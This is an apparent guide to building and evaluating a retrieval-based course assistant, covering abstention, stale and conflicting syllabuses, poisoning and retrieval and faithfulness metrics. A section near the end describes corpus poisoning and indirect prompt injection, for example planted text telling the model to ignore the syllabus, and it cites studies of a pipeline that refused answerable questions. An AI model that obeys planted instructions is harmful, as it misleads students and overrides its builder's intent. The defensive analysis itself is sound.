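| Plain pipeline, strict instruction | 10 | 18–19 |
| MARO, check has no effect on the answer | 0 | 0 |
| MARO, failed check can trigger a refusal | 5–7 | 7–11 |
| Same, with reranking of the combined results | 8 | 6–8 |

The plain pipeline declined every unanswerable question, but it also refused a fifth of the questions it should have answered. In about half of those refusals, at least one relevant passage was among the eight retrieved, and Khoeurn and colleagues blame the strict instruction. The instruction may not be entirely at fault, because all the relevant passages were present in only one of these cases per run. In the others, the model had only part of the evidence, so declining may have been reasonable.

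On most unanswerable questions, the MARO version without refusals hedged by acknowledging the gap and then offering related information. In the calculator example, a hedge would be "The documents don't mention calculators in the exam, but the teacher asked students to use them in class." This answer is grounded and could be useful, but a student in a hurry might well take it as a yes. Adding that the teacher can confirm the rule would be safer.

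Documents often answer only part of a question. For example, a student may ask for the minimum exam mark and the calculator rule in one message when the syllabus contains only the mark. The system should give the mark and decline to answer the part about calculators. Most tests score each question as a whole, so *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) scores the parts separately.

Instructions to abstain fail when the retrieved text contains a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question under several conditions. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a relevant passage with a plausible false one and expected the model to decline. This is difficult because the altered passage is still sufficient by the definition above, and the model can detect the change only if another passage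 or its own memory contradicts it.

How a prompt lets the model decline also affects how often it answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed two of the five answer options for each group of questions about long texts, leaving some questions with no correct option. Models still picked an answer for 17% to 100% of these questions. Adding an explicit "none" option reduced the range to 10% to 56%, but ten of the eleven models then also wrongly chose "none" more often on questions that still had a correct option. These figures don't carry over directly to a course assistant, because choosing from a list is easier than judging a passage, but the assistant faces the same trade-off between answering when it should decline and declining when it should answer.

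### Checking the evidence separately

Another model call can judge whether the context is sufficient before the generator's answer reaches the student. Declining whenever this check fails would throw away correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined its verdict with the generator's own estimate that its answer is right. They fitted a formula of this kind to examples:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s + c·p))

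Here *s* is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, *p* is the generator's estimate, and fitting determines *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose they are 2, −1.5 and −3. An answer with *p* = 0.9 then has a 10% chance of being wrong if the context is sufficient and a 33% chance if it isn't. If the builder sets the limit at 25%, the student would see only the answer with sufficient context. Adjusting the limit shifts the balance between the two errors without changing the prompt or the model.

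Compared with the generator's confidence alone, the combination raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma at the strictest settings on one benchmark, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on a harder benchmark. For questions about course rules, a builder might do better to ignore the generator's confidence, since a model can be very confident about a penalty because it appeared in many other syllabuses.

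A failed check can also trigger another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a model reads the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing, and has another model search for it. For example, when a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies, the first search finds nothing on allergies, but a second search for "rashes" finds the missing information. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. That test compares answers with reference answers, so it favors continued searching and doesn't show how often the system declines when there is nothing to find. In the Minecraft test, repeated searching made unsupported replies more common, but the answering model judged its own evidence.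 It is unclear whether a separate checker avoids this problem.

### Training a model to decline

Joren and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages. In 400 cases where the context was insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model then declined less often, and on one benchmark its refusals fell from 9.2% to 2.0% while its wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The mix of examples may explain this. Only 44% of the questions in that benchmark's data had sufficient context, so roughly 700 of the 2,000 examples still trained the model to answer without adequate evidence.

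A more careful design gives the model the same question with increasing amounts of evidence. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains the model to decline until the evidence is complete and to answer from then on. With the question about homework handed in on Tuesday, for example, the model would learn to decline when it has only the calendar and to answer when it also has the late-work rule. At each step, the method compares two probabilities:

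score = log P(answer) − log P(decline)

The score is the log of the answer's probability divided by the refusal's, so it is positive when the model favors answering. If the answer has a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Training should make the score turn positive exactly when the evidence becomes complete. Training on each amount of evidence separately can still leave the scores close to zero around that point, so a small change in the passages could change the decision.

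Few course teams will train their own model, but they can make some unanswerable questions answerable by adding the missing information to the documents. The Madrid prototype lets instructors read students' questions and the system's replies. If several students ask about calculators, the teacher can add a sentence about them to the syllabus.

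## What happens when the documents are outdated, contradictory or tampered with?

The statistics course's index still holds both the 2025 syllabus, which sets a late penalty of 10% a day, and the 2026 syllabus, which sets 5%. The answer a student gets depends on which rule the retriever passes to the generator, and on what the generator does if it receives both.

### Two versions of one rule

The two late-work chunks have nearly the same embedding. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where a question is almost equally similar to both versions. Any small difference in similarity can come from other text in the chunks. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the question was at (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the 2026 chunk is at (0.10, 0.70) and the 2025 chunk is at (0.11, 0.70) because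 their reading lists name different books. The 2026 chunk scores 0.707 and the 2025 chunk scores 0.717, so the difference in reading lists makes the old rule rank first.

Naming the version in the question helps surprisingly little. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, although the setting was only added in 2.1. The search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven because the pages for later versions describe the setting. They also wrote 869 questions about versioned software documentation and 547 about amended UK laws. With plain embedding search, four language models answered 34% to 58% of the software questions correctly and 21% to 26% of the legal ones. Most of these questions depend on the version, so a course assistant would score higher in ordinary use.

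### What the generator does with both rules

If both syllabus chunks reach the generator and neither shows its year, a good answer gives both figures and points out that they conflict. Models seldom do this. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting facts in texts of about 1,000 words, and almost every query produced one answer with no mention of the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages comments, but the models still missed most of the conflicts without that instruction.

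Telling a model to point out contradictions between documents helps somewhat. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of contradictory documents and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in 35% of 1,500 answers. In one answer where it did not, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

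Larger models probably do better, but they also gloss over disagreement between documents. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-32B documents on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half of the claims in the answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Prompts that asked for balance changed this share by less than two percentage points. Ordinary grounding checks pass such claims because they treat all the documents as one source and look for support anywhere in it, so if one document says "10%" and another says "5%", they would pass either figure.

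When documents give conflicting rules, the one a model follows may depend on details unrelated to the course. According to *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models follow dates more reliably than labels about how trustworthy a source is, and they generally do better when the newest source comes last in the prompt. If the passages have dates, a builder could therefore sort them from oldest to newest.

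Repetition can also affect which source a model trusts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, had 13 open models choose between two tables that gave different facts about an invented person, place or product. Most models preferred tables from government agencies and newspapers to tables from individuals and social media users. When the social media table appeared twice, the preference flipped, even if both copies came from the same user. It did not flip when the table appeared once with two users named above it, so the repeated text seems to matter more than the number of sources. Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

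In the statistics course, an FAQ might copy the 10% from the 2025 syllabus, so the generator could receive the old rule twice and the new one once.

### When only the old rule arrives

With a top-k of 2, the generator may receive only the 2025 rule. It could then reject the rule only from its own memory, which models rarely do. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, such as who directed a film, and then asked about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models kept their own answer more often when the fact was well known, and a late penalty is not a well-known fact.

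Builders usually want a model to follow its documents, but the model then repeats their errors too. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real cases in medicine, law, software and platform policies where official advice was once right and later changed. Among questions that a model answered correctly without any document, adding one outdated document made 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's answers wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. With one outdated document, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly. Course assistants need a similar instruction to follow their documents, so their builders have to rely on those documents being right.

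Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was either still valid or already replaced. The models' answers hardly changed. When the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. This suggests that a label such as "Syllabus 2025" helps a model much less than a statement such as "These rules applied until 31 August 2026".

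### How old and duplicate rules get into the corpus

The simplest cause is that teachers add files each term and nobody removes the old ones. Replacing a file doesn't always help. If the pipeline adds the new file's chunks without deleting the old file's, the system can still retrieve outdated rules that are no longer in the folder, so staff who check there will find nothing wrong.

Parallel sections of one course make the problem worse. Suppose six teachers each teach a section of the statistics course with their own late penalty, and the index holds two years of syllabuses. It then contains twelve nearly identical chunks about late work, only one of which is right for a given student. If the retriever ranks them essentially at random, the right chunk is in the top two in a sixth of cases. With a top-k of 10, it is retrieved in five-sixths of cases, but along with nine wrong ones.

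Institutional regulations are harder to keep track of because no single office holds them all. *A Multi-Agent RAG Architecture for University Information Management* (Bilgin, Gül and Akgün, 2026) describes a chatbot for Bursa Technical University in Turkey, where rules and announcements are spread over PDFs, web pages and notice boards. The index holds 1,425 articles from 97 PDFs published between 2003 and 2025. The chatbot also searches the university's website, which can find announcements missing from the index but may also return pages from past years if the university hasn't taken them down. The University of Bonn built a student-advice chatbot on selected official sources, and Plone Conference's *Sovereign by Design* (2026) lists the readiness of the data among the four main difficulties.

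AI-generated study aids are a newer source of duplicates. A teacher might index AI-written lecture summaries beside the transcripts. If a summary replaces the teacher's *n* with the usual *n* − 1, the corpus contradicts itself. Some retrievers also seem to favour AI-written text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this preference to training data in which relevant and irrelevant passages differ in fluency and similar surface features, much as AI-written and human text do.

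Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how AI-written articles can affect search results. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten web pages and added 20 articles that a model had written from them. The AI articles made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top ten results, whether keyword search or a language model did the ranking. Answer accuracy stayed at about 68% to 70% throughout, so testing the answers would not have revealed the change in sources. However, the model wrote these articles to rank well in searches, so ordinary study aids probably displace the originals less.

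The generator may not share this bias toward AI-written passages. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that their apparent advantage disappeared when the passages contained the same amount of answer-bearing content. Changing the ranking is therefore more promising than changing the generator, for example by placing original lectures and readings above generated material, as CourseChat does.

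A study guide can also contain information from a source that has since been deleted. If a model wrote the guide from the 2025 syllabus, the 10% figure stays in the guide after the syllabus is deleted.

### Keeping the corpus current

Most of the benefit comes from labelling each chunk with its document and version, then searching only the right version. Stuhlmann and colleagues built a graph that records versions and the changes between them, and also tested a metadata filter without the graph. The results below are for the software questions, which GPT-5.4 mini answered.

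| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 40.5% |
| Filter on document and version | 85.5% |
| Graph of versions, without stored changes | 86.1% |
| Full system, with stored changes | 94.4% |

The stored changes help with questions such as "When did the late penalty go down?" Neither syllabus contains the answer, because each gives only its own rule. The system compares consecutive versions during indexing and saves the differences as retrievable text. On the legal questions, the full system scored 68% to 75%, depending on the model, about three times the score of plain search.

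Students rarely name the year, so a pipeline that filters by version should assume the current term unless the question refers to another. Keeping a separate collection for each offering, as CourseChat does, is stricter because a search can't return another section's syllabus even if a filter fails. CourseChat runs on two machines, each with its own copy of the index, so a correction has to reach both.

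Favouring the newest document is a weaker fix. Ahmed and colleagues added document dates to the ranking, which cut by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of answers that outdated documents made wrong. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports that sorting by date can push relevant passages down the list. Old documents can also still be valid. Bilgin and colleagues describe all 97 of the Bursa PDFs as active regulations, so one from 2003 can still be in force.

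Amendments make it even harder to rely on the newest document, because they often change only part of an older one. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives a construction example with three documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. The permanent station box now needs Grade 40 concrete, but retaining walls that are not attached to it may remain at Grade 30. Finding the correct requirements means following the changes through all three documents. If a university amends its exam regulations this way, a staff member who knows the rules could combine the documents into one text for indexing.

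Incomplete version labels can do harm. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The models saw the title, date and abstract of both standards. For 24 replaced standards, the researchers removed the replacement from the official record, so that it listed the old standard as in force.

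| Model | Caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Caught with the faulty record, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record might be incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the replaced standards they had begun to miss, but they also went back to wrongly flagging those that newer standards had only updated. A course pipeline that marks every undated file "current" by default would create this kind of record, so leaving the status blank seems safer.

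These measures do not replace deleting outdated text. When a term ends, staff can remove the old chunks or move them to an archive that students search only when they ask about past years. If the metadata of each generated study aid names its source, the command that removes a source's chunks can also remove the study aids made from it. Staff can quickly confirm that the old text is gone by asking a few questions whose answers have changed, such as the one on late homework.

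### Planted statements and hidden instructions

Errors in the corpus can also be deliberate, since anyone who can add text to it can plant a false statement. In a course, that might include every student if the pipeline indexes the discussion forum or a shared folder. A post claiming that the teacher has moved the deadline to Friday would closely match a question about the deadline.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured the effect of planted passages on 100 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each planted passage supported a false answer, and the generator, Llama 3 8B, received five passages per question. The false answer appeared in 17 replies with no planted passages, 60 with one per question, and 96 with five. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did little better, with counts of 8, 57 and 95.

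Some of these replies mention the false answer only to reject it, so Dahal and Xiong had a language model judge which replies endorsed it. The table gives the number of replies that endorsed the false answer per 100 questions, with one planted passage per question. The second set contains questions that people typed into Google.

| Defence | Questions combining facts | Google questions |
|---|---|---|
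| None | 35 | 42 |
| Instruction to be wary of unreliable evidence | 61 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 11 | 7 |

The warning made things worse, and it isn't clear why. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then has the model compare the remaining ones with its own memory. It worked well here, but its effect on accuracy when nothing has been tampered with is uncertain, because the judge couldn't determine whether 147 of its answers to 200 untampered questions of the first kind were correct. It would probably protect course rules less than general facts, since the model has no memory of the real deadline to compare with the planted one.

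Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores and decline to answer when they find one. On the first set, the two best detectors caught 59 of the 60 affected replies when each question had one planted passage, but none of the 96 when each had five. Planted passages that fill the whole context probably look alike, so none stands out.

The search method affects how often attacks using planted text succeed. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding search, reduced the success rate of 50 attacks designed against embedding search from 38% to 0%. Attacks designed against both kinds of search still succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases. Success rates also ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, and no attacks succeeded in a test on a Wikipedia collection. These results vary too much to predict the risk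 for a particular course.

Planted text can also contain instructions for the model, a method called indirect prompt injection. A planted sentence might tell the model to ignore the syllabus or recommend a particular website. The model receives the builder's prompt, the passages and the question as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer which parts are instructions and which are source material. A person reading the original file may not see the planted sentence, because converters can extract text that isn't visible on the page.

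Developers train models to give the builder's instructions priority, with partial success. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models do this when instructions conflict. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.9%, and GPT-5 mini, at its low reasoning setting, 86.4%. Even the best-scoring model could still fail if someone can keep trying.

The most dependable protection is therefore to control who can add documents. A course can index only files from its staff, which also keeps out students' honest mistakes. This excludes some useful forum answers, but the pipeline can still include the teacher's posts. A course assistant that only answers questions is safer than one that can also send messages or look up grades, because a planted instruction could misuse those abilities.

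## How are retrieval and answers measured?

A course team measures its assistant by scoring its results on test questions. To score the search, the team needs to know which chunks should come back for each question. To score accuracy, it needs a reference answer. It needs neither to score grounding, so it can also score grounding on live questions from students.

### Where the test questions come from

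Real student questions make the best test questions. They have the vague wording that makes searches fail, and each kind of question appears about as often as it does in real use. A course that has run before probably has plenty in its forum and the teacher's email, and an assistant already in use collects more in its logs. Staff remove personal details, write a reference answer for each question and mark the chunks that support it. A new course has no student questions yet, but it could ask former students to write some, as Marciniak and colleagues did.

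Teachers can write test questions that cover what students' questions miss. Few students ask what happens after a failed resit, but a wrong answer would do a lot of harm, so the teacher should add that question. The teacher can also test the course's own conventions, such as dividing by *n* for the sample variance. But teachers tend to use the textbook's terms, which probably makes the relevant passages easier to retrieve for their questions than for students' questions.

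A language model can write questions much faster than either group. LlamaIndex's *Retrieval Evaluation* tutorial split an essay into 61 chunks and had GPT-4 write two questions about each in about six minutes. The program records which chunk each question came from, so nobody has to mark the relevant chunks. At that speed, GPT-4 would write 1,000 questions about the 500 chunks of the statistics corpus in under an hour.

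Generated questions often sound like exam questions. One in the tutorial asks for a description of the transition from the IBM 1401 to microcomputers "as mentioned in the text", which a student would be unlikely to type. *RAGAS* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the evaluation tool of the same name, lists six rules for the model that writes its questions. For example, the questions had to be moderately difficult and could not use phrases like "provided context".

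The model also copies errors in the corpus into the test. If it writes a question from the outdated 2025 syllabus, the reference answer will be a penalty of 10%, and the assistant will be marked wrong for correctly answering 5%. It is therefore worth removing old documents before generating the questions and reading the questions afterwards.

Filtering questions automatically can inflate retrieval scores. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) keeps a generated question only if a search for it returns the passage it was generated from in first place. This removes muddled questions, which suits the paper's purpose of training judges. But a team that filtered its test set with its own retriever would throw out every question on which the search fails, and the retriever would score perfectly on the rest.

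### Questions that a single chunk cannot answer

Every question generated from a chunk has an answer in that chunk, so staff need to add other types by hand. The RGB benchmark covers some of these types. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that RGB's handmade test sets check whether a generator can ignore irrelevant passages, decline when the passages hold no answer, combine information from several passages and cope with false statements.

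The test set needs unanswerable questions, such as the one about calculators in the exam, because without them an assistant that never declines looks better than a cautious one. These questions have no relevant chunk, so the team leaves them out of the search scores and counts refusals instead. A handful is not enough, because even if the assistant correctly declines all of 20 unanswerable questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

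A test set with follow-up questions has to include the earlier conversation. CourseChat's topic-finding step would have shown no benefit in a test with only self-contained questions.

For questions that span documents, staff need to mark every chunk the answer depends on. If they mark only the late-work rule for the question about homework handed in on Tuesday, a search that misses the calendar will still get a perfect score.

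The size of the test set limits what a team can conclude. If the search succeeds on 75 of 100 questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a small gain from a new chunk size may well be chance. Comparing the old and new chunk sizes on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat. A team that adjusts its settings until the score improves should also hold back some questions for a final check, since the settings can work better on the questions used to choose them than on new ones.

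### Scoring the search

All the common measures compare the ranked results with the chunks marked as relevant.

- **Hit rate at k** is the share of questions with at least one relevant chunk among the first *k* results.
- **Precision at k** is the number of relevant chunks among the first *k* results, divided by *k*.
- **Recall at k** divides the same number by the count of relevant chunks in the corpus.
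- **Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** averages 1/rank over all questions, where the rank is that of the first relevant chunk. A question with no relevant chunk in the results counts as 0.

The fifth measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives credit for every relevant chunk, but less for those further down the list. Evret, an evaluation library, uses this formula when each chunk is either relevant or not:

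DCG = Σ relⱼ / log₂(j + 1)

Here relⱼ is 1 if the chunk at rank *j* is relevant and 0 if not. A relevant chunk adds 1 to the sum at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. The final score is this sum divided by the sum for a perfect ranking, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the team for the statistics course tests four questions and looks at the first five results for each. The first three questions each have one relevant chunk. The fourth, on the sample variance, has two, the textbook page and the teacher's remark, but the search finds only the textbook page.

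| Question | Rank of first relevant chunk | Hit | Precision at 5 | Recall at 5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late homework | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paired t-test | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Groups with unequal spread | Not found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample variance | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.387 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.15** | **0.625** | **0.458** | **0.472** |

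The hit rate is 3/4 = 0.75, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.458. For the sample variance, a perfect ranking would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The actual ranking scores 0.63, so the nDCG is 0.63 / 1.63 = 0.387.

The hit rate counts the sample variance question as a success, although the generator would receive only the textbook's formula and give the student the wrong number for the homework. Recall shows that half the evidence is missing. Precision looks very low at 0.15, but a question with one relevant chunk can't score above 0.2 when the search returns five chunks.

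The team should calculate these scores at the top-k its pipeline uses. With LlamaIndex's default of 2, the paired t-test chunk at rank 3 never reaches the generator, and the hit rate drops to 0.5. When all *k* chunks go to the generator, their order matters less than whether the relevant ones are included, so recall at that *k* is probably the most useful single number. MRR and nDCG are more useful for choosing a reranker.

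### Search scores that depend on the software

These definitions are standard, but programs don't always follow them. According to ranx's *Metrics*, the reference page of another evaluation library, the hit rate counts questions with at least one relevant result. LlamaIndex does this by default, but its "granular" option counts all the matches, which is much closer to recall. Conversely, according to the reference for Haystack 2.3, the library's recall evaluator defaults to a "single hit" mode, which gives each question 0 or 1 and so calculates a hit rate. For the four questions above, it would report a recall of 0.75 instead of 0.625.

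LlamaIndex's nDCG can differ much more. In the tutorial on the essay, the search returns two chunks, and for one question the only relevant chunk comes first. scikit-learn's *ndcg_score*, which divides by the best possible score, would give 1, but LlamaIndex printed 0.613. That equals 1/1.63, so LlamaIndex apparently divided by the best score possible if both chunks were relevant. Its average over all 122 questions was 0.420. The printed hit rate and MRR imply that the right chunk came first for 66 questions and second for 28, which gives 0.69 under the standard formula. A team that compares its LlamaIndex scores with a published nDCG could therefore conclude that its search is much worse than it is.

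The labels are also tied to one way of splitting the documents. Ru and colleagues criticise recall at k and MRR because a new chunk size produces new chunks that nobody has marked. LlamaIndex matches chunks by identifier and assigns random identifiers by default, so the tutorial sets fixed ones that stay the same between runs. Haystack's evaluators don't clean documents before comparing them, and its reference recommends doing this beforehand. One way to avoid relabelling is to save the sentence that answers each question and count any chunk that contains it as relevant.

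### Faithfulness, step by step

Ragas' *Faithfulness* calculates the grounding score as

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the context supports / all claims in the answer

An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answer, usually does the checking. It splits the answer into claims and then tests whether the retrieved text supports each one.

Suppose a student asks about homework handed in on Tuesday, and the retriever returns the 2026 late penalty and the calendar. The assistant replies, "The deadline was Monday, so your homework is one day late. You lose 5%. A doctor's note cancels the penalty."

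| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The deadline was Monday. | Yes, by the calendar |
| The homework is one day late. | Yes, it follows from the calendar |
| The student loses 5%. | Yes, by the penalty rule |
| A doctor's note cancels the penalty. | No |

The score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the judge had treated the first sentence as a single claim, the score would have been 2/3 = 0.67 for the same answer and passages.

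The judge's prompt needs to define what counts as a claim. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring software, advises leaving out hedges and statements such as "I could not find this in the documentation", so that the judge doesn't penalise the assistant for declining. An answer that consists only of such a statement has no claims, so the formula gives 0/0. The simplest choice is to leave these answers out and report the refusal rate separately. The guide also recommends counting a claim as unsupported if the context doesn't back it, even when the claim is true. Without this rule, a judge might approve the model's lucky guess of 5%, made with only a deadline slide in its context.

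Very different problems can produce the same average score. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and their average faithfulness is 0.95, the assistant may have invented five answers completely or added one unsupported claim to each of 50 answers.

### Relevance and correctness

Context relevance measures how much of the retrieved text is useful for the question. Es and colleagues have a model pick out the sentences that are needed for the answer, and then calculate

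context relevance = sentences picked out / all sentences in the context

If the late-work rule is one sentence in a 40-sentence syllabus chunk, the chunk scores 0.025, even though it contains everything the student needs. The score is designed to penalise large chunks because extra text costs money and can distract the generator. A low score alone therefore doesn't mean that the search has failed.

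Answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question. Es and colleagues calculate it in an unusual way. A model reads only the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then compares each of these with the student's real question *q*, and the score is the average cosine similarity:

answer relevance = (sim(q, q₁) + sim(q, q₂) + … + sim(q, qₙ)) / n

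If three questions written from an answer have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to the original question, the answer relevance score is their mean, 0.90. The score can reveal an answer that covers only part of a question. If the assistant replies "You need at least 40%" to a student who also asked about the resit cap, the questions written from that reply will probably be about a minimum and never mention resits. Answer relevance does not measure whether the answer is true.

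Correctness metrics compare the answer with a reference answer. The strictest is exact match, which Haystack applies character by character. It suits multiple-choice questions but would mark "You lose 5%." wrong if the reference is "5%". Semantic similarity uses a model to compare the meaning of the two texts, so it tolerates different wording. It is risky for rules, because "You lose 10%" and "You lose 5%" differ only in the number and will probably get a high similarity score. An LLM judge that reads both answers can detect the difference, and so can a program that compares them claim by claim, as RAGChecker does.

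### An answer from the old syllabus

Suppose the retriever returns the 2025 late-work rule in the autumn of 2026. The assistant replies, "Homework loses 10% for each day it is late, so you lose 10%." The retrieved chunk supports both claims, so faithfulness is 2/2 = 1.0. The chunk is about late homework, so it is as relevant as the 2026 rule. The response addresses the question, so answer relevance is also high. Under the 2026 rule, however, the student loses 5%. Only comparing the response with the reference answer reveals the mistake.

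A test set will reveal an outdated answer only if its reference answer is up to date. A test set written in 2025 gives "10%" as the right answer, so the assistant would pass until someone corrected the reference answer. If staff updated the corpus but not the test set, the assistant would start failing. Staff should review the test set whenever the rules change, and an expiry date on each reference answer would make this easier.

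TruLens, an open-source evaluation project, addresses the same limit. It checks context relevance, faithfulness (which it calls groundedness) and answer relevance. *The RAG Triad* states that an application that passes all three checks is free of hallucination "up to the limit of its knowledge base", and that if the database contains only accurate information, the answers are accurate too. A database that includes the 2025 syllabus doesn't meet this condition. Even with an accurate corpus, an answer based on the textbook's formula for the sample variance would pass all three checks and still be wrong for the homework.

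### What LlamaIndex and Haystack supply

LlamaIndex and Haystack both include evaluators for retrieval and for answers. The table combines the lists in LlamaIndex's *Evaluating* and deepset's overview of Haystack's evaluators.

| What it measures | LlamaIndex | Haystack | What staff must label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of chunks | Hit rate, MRR, precision, recall, average precision, nDCG | Recall, MRR, mean average precision, nDCG | Relevant chunks |
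| Match with a reference answer | LLM judge, semantic similarity | Exact match, semantic similarity | Reference answers |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Context relevance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Answer relevance | Yes | No dedicated evaluator | Nothing |
| Rules chosen by the builder | Guideline evaluator | General LLM evaluator | Nothing |

Average precision, which appears in both lists, is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the relevant chunks. If a question has two relevant chunks, at ranks 1 and 3, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

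LlamaIndex and Haystack offer nearly the same evaluation tools. LlamaIndex can also generate test questions for search or for whole answers, and its *Usage Pattern (Retrieval)* describes how to write them by hand instead and list the identifiers of the right chunks. Haystack's general evaluator takes any instruction that a model can answer with yes or no. A course team could use it to check whether an answer names the syllabus year, since naming the year would make outdated answers easier for students to spot.

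Reference answers are the only item in the table that tests whether students get the right answer, and writing fifty for the most important rules would take a teacher perhaps an afternoon. A team can run the evaluators that need no labels on the first day, but they don't test this.

### Scores with the same name

LlamaIndex and Haystack both have a component called FaithfulnessEvaluator, but the two calculate different things. The source code in LlamaIndex's *Faithfullness* (LlamaIndex's spelling) passes the whole answer and the retrieved text to a judge. If the judge's reply contains "yes", the answer passes and scores 1.0. Otherwise it scores 0.0. The code matches those three letters anywhere in the reply, so "No, the teacher changed this rule yesterday" would pass the answer by mistake. This should be rare if the judge keeps to a one-word verdict.

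In Haystack's *FaithfulnessEvaluator*, the judge splits the answer into statements, and the score is the share that the context supports. In one example, the answer says that Python is a high-level general-purpose programming language created by George Lucas. The context supports the first statement but names Guido van Rossum as the creator, so the score is 0.5. A strict judge in LlamaIndex would give the same answer 0.

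The difference can change which of two pipelines looks better. Suppose a team tests both on ten questions, and every answer contains five claims.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with all five claims supported | 5 | 8 |
| Answers with four of five claims supported | 5 | 0 |
| Answers with no claims supported | 0 | 2 |
| Average share of supported claims (Haystack's method) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
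| Share of answers that pass (LlamaIndex's method) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A scores higher under Haystack's method, which measures the share of supported claims, and B scores higher under LlamaIndex's, which measures the pass rate. The pass rate is closer to the definition of a grounded answer, which requires support for every claim, but the share of supported claims is better for tracking small improvements. Haystack users can get both, because the evaluator also returns a score for each answer, and the percentage of answers that score exactly 1.0 is a pass rate.

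LlamaIndex's *Usage Pattern (Response Evaluation)* also shows how to check an answer against each retrieved chunk separately, which helps to find the chunk the answer came from. This is a poor test of grounding, though, because a correct answer about homework handed in on Tuesday needs two chunks and could fail against each one alone.

Other tools differ in the same way. Ragas and RAGChecker measure faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, while ARES gives the whole answer a single yes or no. A report that quotes "faithfulness 0.9" should therefore name the tool, its version and the judge model.

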